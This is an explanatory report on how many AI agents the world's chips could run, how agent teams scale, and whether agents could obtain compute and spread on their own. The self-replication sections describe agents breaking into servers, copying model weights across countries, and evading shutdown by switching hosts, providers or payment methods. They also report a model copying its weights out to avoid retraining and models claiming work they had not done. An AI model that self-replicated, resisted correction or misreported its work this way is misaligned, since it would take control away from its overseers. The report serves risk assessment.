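GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token (Blaze Media, *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?*, 2026). At 4 bits per parameter, it fits on a server with eight 80 GB H100s and leaves about 270 GB for the agents' caches. At $2.74 per chip per hour, the server rents for about $22 an hour. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored within a point of each other. Opus 4.8 scored about four points higher, but GLM-5.2 cost less than a fifth as much to run. A 4-bit copy of GLM-5.2 might do slightly worse than these results.

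Inkling-Small comes from the American company Thinking Machines. One B300, which rents for about $7 an hour, can run it with more than 100 GB of memory to spare. A workstation would need several professional graphics cards to have that much fast memory. Mozilla's figure of 40 is for the best open model that runs on a single GPU, which may not be Inkling-Small, but it suggests how much ability a user gives up by renting one chip instead of eight.

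The best open models are too big for most servers. Kimi K3 takes about 1.56 TB in the format Moonshot released. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, recommend running it on a machine with at least eight GB300s, and on more than one such machine for heavy use. Mozilla describes Kimi K3 as open but says most people who have it can't run it.

### What a gaming card can run

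A gaming card can run a small group of agents for days. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (Luo, 2026) adapts Agentopia, a simulated society of AI agents. The original ran 100 agents for ten simulated years on a 397-billion-parameter model. Luo ran five agents in one simulated apartment using Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on an RTX 5070 Ti with 12 GB of memory. To save memory, the server handled one request at a time and limited the context to 24,576 tokens.

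The agents planned their weeks, met one another and reviewed what they had done. The context was too short to hold a year of events, so the software kept full records of only the last five weeks. It replaced older records with summaries of about 200 words, and later shortened those to about 50.

Two of the three runs completed all 52 weeks, and the third stopped after 50 when its prompt became too long. A full run took 33 to 40 hours and produced about 4,400 activity records, or roughly two a minute for all five agents together. About 10% of the records had at least one missing answer. Luo found that 14% to 18% of the descriptions of what agents did alone repeated an earlier one word for word.

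The agents in Luo's experiment had an easy job, because almost nothing they wrote could be wrong. An agent that repairs software or breaks into a network fails if one important step fails, so missing or repeated output in a tenth of its steps would usually ruin the attempt. The experiment is good evidence that cheap hardware can keep agents running for a long time, but it provides very little evidence about whether they could do difficult work.

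A better card can run a better model. According to @IT, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 family includes a 27-billion-parameter version that its licence lets anyone use. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take 13.5 GB, which leaves 18.5 GB on an RTX 5090. If its cache grew as fast as that of the 32-billion-parameter example model, the card would have room for about 70,000 tokens of context, slightly less than the median request in SemiAnalysis's coding sessions. A design like Qwen3.5's, with its fixed-size summaries, could fit about four times as much. The best gaming card could therefore run one coding agent, but several at once would be hard to fit.

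In the most recent estimate, from August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU lagged the best models of any kind by a year or less. If that still holds, a consumer GPU should now run a model about as good as the November 2025 models that RedMonk considered good enough for practical work.

Agents will probably take longer. Small models tend to do better on exam questions than on long tasks, where they have to keep track of many details and recover from mistakes. The largest open models have also grown far beyond the memory of any gaming card, and Mozilla's 23-point drop for a single GPU suggests the difference in ability is now large. New cards are unlikely to help soon, since the memory shortage has raised card prices and apparently delayed one with more memory. For the next year or two, progress on home hardware will have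 to come mainly from more capable models that fit in the same 12 to 32 GB of memory.

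## How many agents could the world's chips run?

According to an October 2026 estimate listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, the memory that manufacturers ship from 2025 through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million agents running at once on today's most capable models, or billions on efficient open-weight ones. Other estimates range from 100,000 to 80 million "digital workers" for a single company, mostly because of differences in what was counted. In early 2026, demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Adding agents doesn't always increase output proportionally, especially when they all work on one hard problem.

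### Dividing the chips by the agents

All these estimates divide the available computing by what one agent needs. If the estimate starts from a number of chips, the formula is:

Number of agents = chips × share of chips that run agents × agents per chip

Chip designers had sold about 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Each has room for 31 agents running the 32-billion-parameter example model with 32,768 tokens of context, so together they could hold 46.5 million agents. If each agent needs 262,144 tokens, a chip has room for only 3, and the total drops to 4.5 million. If the owners also use their chips for training and experiments more than half the time, as OpenAI probably did in 2025, the total falls to about 2 million, less than a twentieth of the first figure.

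The first estimates covered only one developer's hardware. Steinhardt's estimate of 1.5 million copies assumed that they would run on the chips that had trained the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reasoned similarly in 2024 when he described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter". That approach suits a closed model, which runs only where its developer allows. Copies of an open-weight model could in principle multiply until they filled most of the world's chips, so more recent estimates tend to cover chips worldwide.

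### What the memory shipped through 2027 could run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from high-bandwidth memory because it limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They calculate how many GB300s could be built with the memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiply by the number of agents one GB300 can run. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI Codex.

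The estimate depends most on the choice of model. According to Epoch AI, the same chips could run 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5 or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a Fable 5 agent uses roughly 30 to 60 times as much hardware. The DeepSeek figure is firmer because anyone can load the model onto a server and measure how many sessions it supports, while Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Fable 5. Epoch AI's method also draws on the cost of an agent-hour, which only roughly indicates how much hardware an agent uses.

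An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee. Li and Bye therefore equate the agents on top models with about 140 to 700 million full-time workers, and those on DeepSeek V4 Pro with 8 billion. By comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. These comparisons cover only hours worked, and in an hour an agent may do much more than a person or may lose the time to a mistake.

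The headline range of 33 to 171 million agents applies only if all the chips run agents. In practice, some will be used to train models or select advertisements, and others will sit unused until data centres are built. If a fifth of the capacity went to agents, the range would fall to between 7 and 34 million.

Li and Bye also checked whether customers would pay for so many agents. At current API prices, selling that same 20% of the computing would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has been growing fivefold a year, but even at that rate it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so there will be a glut unless demand grows faster.

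The revenue range assumes 30 to 60 million agents, with a fifth of them sold at about $50 an hour. One reader, Duane McMullen, objected that API prices have been halving every quarter. If prices fall 47% a quarter, which is Roodman's rate, $50 would become about $2 after five quarters, and revenue would fall by the same proportion if the number of agents stayed the same. But that number would rise, because prices fall partly when developers find ways to run an equally good model on less hardware. The number of agents by the end of 2027 could then be well above Li and Bye's range, even if memory shipments are exactly as projected.

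### Turning tokens into workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks its models could do. It divided the tokens GPT-5 produced in a day by the tokens a person would need for a day's work.

Epoch AI estimated GPT-5's daily output from OpenAI's computing capacity and from ChatGPT's usage. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, which could do about 10²⁵ operations a day, allowing for idle capacity. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, with a quarter added for API customers, that makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a middle estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

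A person thinking at 380 words a minute, the speed Steinhardt used, gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, GPT-5's 19 trillion tokens a day were equivalent to the thinking of about 80 million people.

But models often need far more tokens than people do. On software tasks that METR had timed, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens cover only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined this approach with the one based on thinking speed and estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

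The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, so readers shouldn't rely much on the middle figure. Tokens per finished task is still the better of the two measures because it accounts for how wordy the model is, but it applies only to tasks the model can finish. In 2025, GPT-5 couldn't have replaced 7 million employees, since nearly every job includes tasks it couldn't do however many tokens it used.

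An older method compares computers with brains. If a human brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day match about 100,000 brains, or about one-seventieth of 7 million. Nobody has measured how many operations a brain does, and guesses vary enormously. The method also ignores how the model uses its operations, so it would give the same answer for a capable model and a useless one of the same size.

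### Why the estimates are so far apart

| Estimate | Hardware | What counts as one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, brain comparison | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | 10¹⁵ operations a second | 100,000 |
| Epoch AI, tokens and tasks combined | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | A person's daily work | 7 million |
| Epoch AI, thinking speed | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million |
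| Li and Bye, top models | All chips the memory of 2025–27 allows | A session that never stops | 33–171 million |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | All chips the memory of 2025–27 allows | A session that never stops | 1.9 billion |

Some of these estimates agree better than they seem to. OpenAI was using about 10–15% of the world's running AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If every other owner had used its chips the same way, there would have been 47 to 70 million workers worldwide, including OpenAI's 7 million. Two years of growth at 2.6-fold a year would raise that to between 320 and 470 million by the end of 2027, within Li and Bye's range of 140 to 700 million full-time workers. Some of this agreement is luck, given how wide the 2025 interval is, but it suggests that hundreds of millions of full-time equivalents is a reasonable figure for late 2027, if the chips ran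 little else.

A count of agents means little without their speed, because an owner can make agents faster by putting fewer on each chip. The personal website 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that the world's chips could run only 6.8 million agents in March, but that these could write as much code and text as 68 to 680 million people. The same agents would be no faster than a person at clicking through ordinary desktop software, where they need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, has a leading company running only about a million copies, but at 50 times human thinking speed.

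### Is demand outgrowing the chips?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* compared the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people seemed to want. Epoch AI assumed that all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 were serving one model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and that every user got at least 35 tokens a second. These chips included 1.9 million GB200s, which have less memory than GB300s, and made up about 40% of the world's peak computing power. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them per token, and was the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index at the time.

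For a rack of 72 GB200s and requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the time to complete one batch comes out as:

Time in milliseconds = max(1.5 × users, 869 + 0.5 × users)

As in Erdil's formula, the limit is either the time spent on arithmetic (the first term) or the time spent reading memory (the second, which here includes the caches). Only the longer time counts, because the chips can start processing the next users' prompts while generating answers for the current ones. The best batch size, where the two times are equal, is 869 users, or 130 with 25,000 tokens of input.

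Real systems fall short of this. When Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of a nearly identical model, the best fit had chips reaching 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds for each token. The corrections lowered the estimate for a rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The results for all the chips together were:

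| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Most users at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The last column is the output divided by 35. A context 16 times as long cuts the output by a factor of 40, so coding agents need far more hardware than chatbots for the same number of users. But the output in the bottom row is too low for most agents, because Epoch AI had the chips process each prompt from scratch.

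Demand is harder to measure. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures include input tokens, and both had been growing about tenfold a year. Chips running a model like Kimi K2.6 could still have handled all this traffic, at least with short and medium contexts.

Epoch AI then asked what would happen if programmers everywhere used AI as heavily as those at the biggest technology companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which works out at roughly 1 million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has around 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. Those daily users alone would need about 200 million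 output tokens a second at Meta's rate, or 4 billion at Apple's. With long contexts, the world's chips might not have been able to generate that many.

Capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, so if demand kept growing tenfold a year, the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple annually. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was probably near and might already have begun, particularly for agents with long contexts. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. Epoch AI expected large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Those users wouldn't necessarily be worse off, because small models were improving fast enough to soon match the best models of the time.

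The rise in GPU rents during 2026 fits this forecast, but the drop in B300 contract prices in November does not, although one month is too little to show that supply has caught up. The later estimate that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year narrows the gap, but it is still wide. A more serious weakness is that the tenfold growth is in tokens of every kind, from large and small models, and many of them take very little computation to process.

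### Agents now use more tokens than people

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from many applications to many companies' models, publishes some of the best data on who uses tokens. In August 2026, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens through the service and people used 1.4 trillion, on a seven-day average, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Agents and people had used the same amount in February, but over the next six months agents' use grew 14-fold and people's grew 2.8-fold.

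More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts. Excluding those, agents used at most 1.1 trillion tokens, less than the 1.4 trillion tokens, cached ones included, that people used. So although agents used five times as many tokens as people in total, they don't necessarily need five times as much arithmetic. They do need a lot of memory for their caches.

OpenRouter is only one platform, and it attracts developers who like to switch between models. It also has to guess who is behind each access key, so it sorts keys into agentic, human and mixed using a score based on seven signals, such as how often requests use tools and how long the gaps between them are. The mixed group grew 4.7-fold over the same six months, and the size of the agents' lead depends on how that group is divided between agents and humans. Agents' use rose unevenly, with dips in April and July.

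Other evidence points the same way, though. Quilici and colleagues report that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of commercial inference services, with more than 95% of the input coming from cache. They also report that OpenAI's business customers began spending more on agents than on ChatGPT in April 2026. These figures don't show how many agents are running. A single coding agent can use as many tokens in an afternoon as thousands of short chats, so token counts can rise very quickly without many more agents or users.

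### Do twice as many agents do twice as much work?

More agents can do proportionally more work if the work comes in separate pieces. A company that answers 10,000 customer emails with 100 agents can answer 20,000 with 200, and a criminal who tries the same known attack on many websites gains in the same way. Extra agents help much less on a single hard problem.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) tested this on 12 difficult tasks, such as speeding up GPU code, writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check, and exploiting a flaw in a browser. Each agent ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on the best gaming card, and had 12 hours to improve its solution. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted.

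When agents worked alone, the benefit of adding more soon faded. The first 20 agents achieved 60–94% of the improvement that about 100 brought, and the first 50 achieved 81–100%. A simple statistical model explains why. If the scores of N agents follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of them will be roughly:

Best score ≈ μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

On a task of sorting a network's items into categories, single agents averaged 52.1 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 11.8. Because the square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly, going from 100 agents to 200 would raise the expected best score by less than 3 points.

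Agents scored higher on average when they worked together. Wang and colleagues put agents in teams of ten that shared a forum, where they posted what they had tried and how it had scored. On the same task, a team averaged 79.0 points, while the best of ten separate agents got 69.1. With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Across all 12, the best team's score was on average 27% higher. The largest gain was on the mathematical proof, where the score rose from 19.0 to 54.8.

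Ten teams of ten agents beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tested a team of 100. On each of those tasks, a single team also scored lower with 100 agents than with 64. Agents copied one another's successes, which helped small teams improve quickly but probably led large ones to settle on one approach too early. The evidence on large teams is thin, with only one to five runs for each size, and the forum's index showed the largest teams only new and unread posts. The study also relies on automatic scoring. Without it, someone would have to identify the best of the ten teams' answers, which can be as hard as the task itself.

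Such an experiment needs little hardware. Using the example model's figures, 100 agents would fit on about four B300s if their contexts stayed near 32,768 tokens, and renting the chips for 12 hours would cost around $350. Wang and colleagues priced their agents by GPU time and found that a team of ten cost about as much as one or two agents running OpenAI's far stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. For the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the small model's teams did better on four of eight tasks. On the browser exploit, the best of ten teams got about 17% further than the best of 100 separate agents. Safety tests that use one agent at a time may therefore underestimate what someone with a few rented chips could do.

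Large projects are also limited by how well the work can be divided, coordinated and combined. The economist Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that this might hold back even millions of automated researchers. Forecasts in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research generally leave it out. Suppose, for example, that a tenth of a project has to happen in a fixed order, such as waiting for one experiment before designing the next, and that agents can share the rest perfectly. Ten agents would finish the project 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred would finish it 9.2 times as fast, and a million would finish it just under ten times as fast.

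Better organisation could raise the limit, but more supervision doesn't always help. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager agent that assigned work and collected reports, the teams did worse on all three tasks in the comparison than agents working alone. The other agents had to wait for the manager and could learn of one another's discoveries only through it.

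## Could agents obtain computing and spread without their owners' help?

In laboratory tests, AI agents have broken into deliberately weak servers, installed a model there and started it. The best success rate rose from 6% to 81% between Claude models released nine months apart. Those servers had no defences and already contained suitable GPUs, which would be hard to find on the open internet. An agent that calls a company's model needs hardly any hardware to copy itself, but the company can cut it off.

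### What an agent would need

*RepliBench*, a set of tests that Britain's AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides self-replication into four abilities: getting hold of the agent's own weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up a working copy on new hardware, and keeping that copy running without anyone regaining control of it. An agent that uses an open-weight model can simply download the weights, while one that calls a closed model needs an account with the provider instead of the weights.

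It also needs time. A population of agents grows only if each copy produces more than one working copy, on average, before somebody removes it:

New copies per agent = attempts before removal × chance that an attempt succeeds

If an agent can make three attempts to copy itself before it is detected, and each has a one-in-four chance of success, it leaves 0.75 copies on average and the population dies out. With five attempts, it leaves 1.25 and the population grows. Quick detection can therefore stop the spread even when many attempts succeed.

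### The 2025 baseline

Black, Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a benchmark of 86 tasks in 20 families, including opening a simulated cloud account and sending a cryptocurrency payment. They tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, though the models succeeded at many of its components.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so for nine families. This threshold is low, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. A real agent might get only one chance at some steps, because a failure could expose it.

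No model passed the test that required getting past an identity check, and models also had trouble setting up copies that would keep running. However, the scores may understate what the models could do, because some refused a task after noticing that the environment was simulated, or reported finishing work they hadn't started.

By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. The models were better at obtaining money and computing than at installing copies and keeping access to the machines, and AISI had tested the steps separately. If four independent steps each succeed 60% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

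### Palisade's test of the whole sequence

The research group Palisade tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told agents to break into a server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | All runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
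|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% |

Refusals make a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its success rate over all runs was 15%.

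The Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves, because their own weights are closed. An Opus 4.6 agent that spread this way would have a much weaker successor, as Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts.

In one demonstration, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada with a single prompt. Without further human help, the model copied its own weights to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one to India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Such chains aren't reliable, though. In a separate experiment with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% on the first machine, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If those chances are independent, about one in a thousand attempts would get through all three.

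The target machines were much easier to break into than real ones. Each had one simple flaw, had no firewall or intrusion detection, and kept login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The prompt also gave the agent the target's address. The 81% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed on the internet.

The improvement between models is more informative because they all faced the same target. Claude Opus 4 already gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs, so the test was too easy to show progress in hacking. But it usually failed to copy the weights or start the model. Nearly all of the rise from 6% to 81% therefore came from better installation, which is useful on any machine an agent has entered.

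Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to spreading outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have suitable GPUs and that current open-weight models can break into. Few servers on the internet have such GPUs. A growing supply could give an agent more targets, but most new chips go to large companies, which can afford good security.

The number of vulnerable machines would limit the spread more than the speed of copying. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically need ten days to detect an intruder, according to a figure the researchers cite. Starting from one copy, a population that doubled every hour would pass 33 million after 25 hours, about as many as all the H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026, but it would run out of vulnerable machines long before that.

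Some outside experts doubted that an agent could move between computers unnoticed. Copying hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Qwen3.5-122B's files come to about 119 GB. But large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI models, and the objection is weaker for smaller models. Qwen3.6-27B's weights would take only 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

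### Would an agent try?

Palisade told its agents to replicate, so its test measured ability, not inclination. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its own evaluations. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Such behaviour is possible, but most of the evidence comes from situations that researchers built to provoke it.

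The motive to spread can also come from a person who releases an agent built to do so. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted by Live Science, thought that criminals using agents for familiar kinds of attack were a more realistic near-term concern than a leading model roaming the internet.

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into other people's computers and breaking out of a confined environment from full escape. By October 2026, AI systems had done the first two, but full escape remained hypothetical.

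### Spreading without GPUs

An agent might not need GPUs. An Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), looked at cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested.

Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in tests that left out some security steps. But GLM-5.2 is far too large for television boxes. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach its level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and thought that small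 models carrying their own weights might spread soon afterwards.

A group of such devices would be extremely slow. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter's account of the study, reports that 15 television boxes costing about $55 each together ran a 26-billion-parameter model at 0.39 tokens a second. That is less than a twentieth of Steinhardt's estimate of human thinking speed. At that speed, writing the 413 output tokens of a typical request in SemiAnalysis's coding sessions would take nearly 18 minutes, plus the time needed to read the context.

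Zhou and Freeman expected the number of copies to take days to double. At one doubling every three days, a single copy would become a million in two months. Defenders would have much more time than against an ordinary computer worm, but they would have no central point to shut off, and many owners never update their household devices.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work technically interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He didn't consider running a small model on cheap televisions a security crisis. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it was reasonable to consider the possibility but said nobody yet knew how likely it was.

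### Could an agent pay its own rent?

An agent with an income could rent computing power instead of stealing it. In the forum post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) considered a scenario in which a GPU costs $1 an hour and an agent can steadily earn that much. Each copy could then pay for itself, and the number of copies could grow exponentially. Segerie expected growth to level off eventually, but thought the agents might persist like an endemic virus.

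How much the agent must earn to break even depends heavily on its model. On a fully used H100, each copy of the 32-billion-parameter example model would need to earn 39 cents an hour. A server that can run Kimi K3 costs about $58 an hour, although several agents could share that server as well. An agent that can do its work with a small model needs far less money, and improvements in small models could lower its costs much faster than new chips do.

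An agent might struggle to earn even 39 cents, because anyone can run the same open-weight model at the same cost without having to hide from the police. Competition between legitimate owners would push the price of ordinary work down towards the cost of running the model, leaving little profit for an agent with the extra expense of staying hidden. The agent would then have to rely on donations, fraud or stolen computing.

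A sceptic in the comments objected instead that self-replicating agents would live on the fringes of society, constantly avoiding attempts to shut them down, and would need to keep improving as fast as the leading laboratories with a tiny fraction of the computing power. The sceptic was more worried about misaligned models that companies would deliberately use for sensitive tasks. The sceptic also argued that researchers first proposed replication tests because they were a convenient measure of ability, not because replication was a likely route to disaster.

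AI companies have also given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter level of protection. OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't delay a model's release.

### Could the world keep such agents away from GPUs?

Segerie's commenters disagreed about this. One thought shutting the agents out completely would be extremely hard, because untracked gaming cards and data-centre chips are spread around the world and many companies rent them out with minimal identity checks. Agents with money could also get people to act for them. Even if the United States and its allies imposed strict controls, other countries might keep laxer rules to attract business. Another participant reported renting three servers with eight H100s each the week before, without any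 identity check. Those 24 chips would hold 168 copies of the example model.

The sceptic accepted that it might be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing. The sceptic also pointed out that a larger operation is easier to detect and shut down.

The commenter who thought a complete shutdown would be hard conceded that such agents probably couldn't get 5% of the world's GPUs, or enough to compete with a well-resourced company. The world could keep most of the supply from them, and their position would get worse as governments and manufacturers handled new chips more carefully. The commenter claimed only that agents of roughly human ability might be difficult to eliminate, and didn't think survival alone would let them do great damage.

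Agents that obtained 20,000 H100s, only about a thousandth of the computing power running in mid-2026, could run 140,000 copies of the example model. But renting those chips would cost about $40 million a month, and it is hard to move that much money without a bank, a cloud company or the police noticing. A few hundred agents would cost less than $100,000 a month, which an operation could more easily hide among ordinary customers' payments. Payment controls therefore seem useful for limiting the number of such agents but unlikely to eliminate them.

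The commenters also considered whether agents outside anyone's control could catch up with the laboratories if governments slowed AI development, since the agents wouldn't obey the slowdown. The sceptic replied that governments able to coordinate a major slowdown could probably restrict rogue agents too. Another participant thought such restrictions would reduce the danger but not remove it, and guessed that capable rogue agents might make a slowdown 20% less likely to work.

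### Agents that borrow a provider's model

The supply of GPUs matters much less to an agent that doesn't run its own model. The March 2026 forum post *Personality Self-Replicators* describes how such an agent could spread. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became very popular early that year. An OpenClaw agent gets its instructions and character from a few text files of about 50 KB, and everything else in the harness is free to download. The files for the model Qwen3.5-122B are more than two million times as large.

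To copy itself, the agent only has to put those files on another server and start OpenClaw there. An ordinary cheap server is enough, so a GPU shortage wouldn't prevent copying, although it could make tokens more expensive.

An agent that uses a model through an API needs little hardware but is expensive to run. At the API prices in Li and Bye's calculation, an agent on a leading model costs about $50 an hour, or $36,000 a month if it runs continuously. Renting an H100 costs $2,000 a month. The agent could save money by using a cheaper model or staying idle most of the time, but then it would get less done.

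*Personality Self-Replicators* identifies four ways to stop such agents:

- The hosting company can switch off the server.
- The model provider can block the account.
- Payment companies can cut off the money.
- Security researchers can exploit flaws in the harness.

None of these measures is certain to work, since the agent might change hosts or providers, use cryptocurrency, or run on a harness whose developers have fixed the flaws. Providers also have to distinguish it from thousands of legitimate agents that make similar requests. The post compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which would mean scams, spam and wasted computing rather than a threat to civilisation. It also warns that the agents could evolve, because copies whose files make them better at spreading would become more common.

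One commenter had expected agents like these to spiral out of control within weeks or months. The commenter had since withdrawn that prediction because the agents weren't yet autonomous enough, but still thought the remaining gap was small. The post's author put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams started by people. Open-weight models were still bad at long tasks, so a capable agent had to use a model from one of a few companies, and those companies could intervene.

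That protection has weakened. Another commenter, who used an OpenClaw agent for research, found that it rarely acted without asking permission. The commenter expected the danger to grow once open-weight models matched Claude Opus 4.6, which they thought would take six to nine months. GLM-5.2, whose safeguards users can remove, has since roughly matched the newer Opus 4.7 on command-line tasks.

An agent that switched to GLM-5.2 would again need powerful hardware, unless it bought tokens from a company that hosts the model. An agent buying tokens would still depend on a provider, but blocking the agent would require action by every company willing to sell it access.

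## Has the growth in agents brought more harm so far?

Agents have already attacked companies and governments without needing to copy themselves, but there is no good evidence yet that ordinary people face more cyber incidents because of them. Polls of US adults found no detectable rise in such incidents over the summer of 2026, but the polls were taken before a series of attacks on organisations in October. In the documented cases, the agents needed so little computing power that a chip shortage would hardly have stopped them.

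### Numbers and skill

Whether more chips bring more harm depends on what limits the harm. For any kind of attack:

Expected successes = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt

More agents raise the number of attempts, and more capable agents raise the chance of success.

Fraud grows mainly with the number of agents. A scammer with ten times as many agents can approach about ten times as many people, at least until spam filters and wary victims adapt. In CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam*, Colin Ferris of the security company Silverfort said that before AI, personalising even 50 phishing messages was too much work. Mass probing of websites also grows with the number of agents.

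Finding a rare flaw in well-tested software depends more on the agents' skill than on their number. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one. A hundred such agents would have a 1% chance, and it would take 10,000 to raise that to 63%. With a better model that had a 1 in 100 chance, a hundred agents would be enough to reach 63%. These figures assume that the agents' attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same place, so adding agents would help less than the figures suggest.

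Some attacks need both skill to develop an exploit and numbers to try it on millions of sites. In 2026, several security researchers used AI to develop an exploit for PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of the websites whose server language is identifiable. After PHP's maintainers announced the flaws in October, Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"*.

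Agents' skill also helps defenders. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious software flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The count is a poor measure of harm because many of the disclosures came from people trying to fix the flaws before criminals found them.

### What the polls could have detected

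Falkman Olsson and Edelman (2026), in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared the Epoch AI and Ipsos polls from June and September. How much their result rules out depends on the number of respondents:

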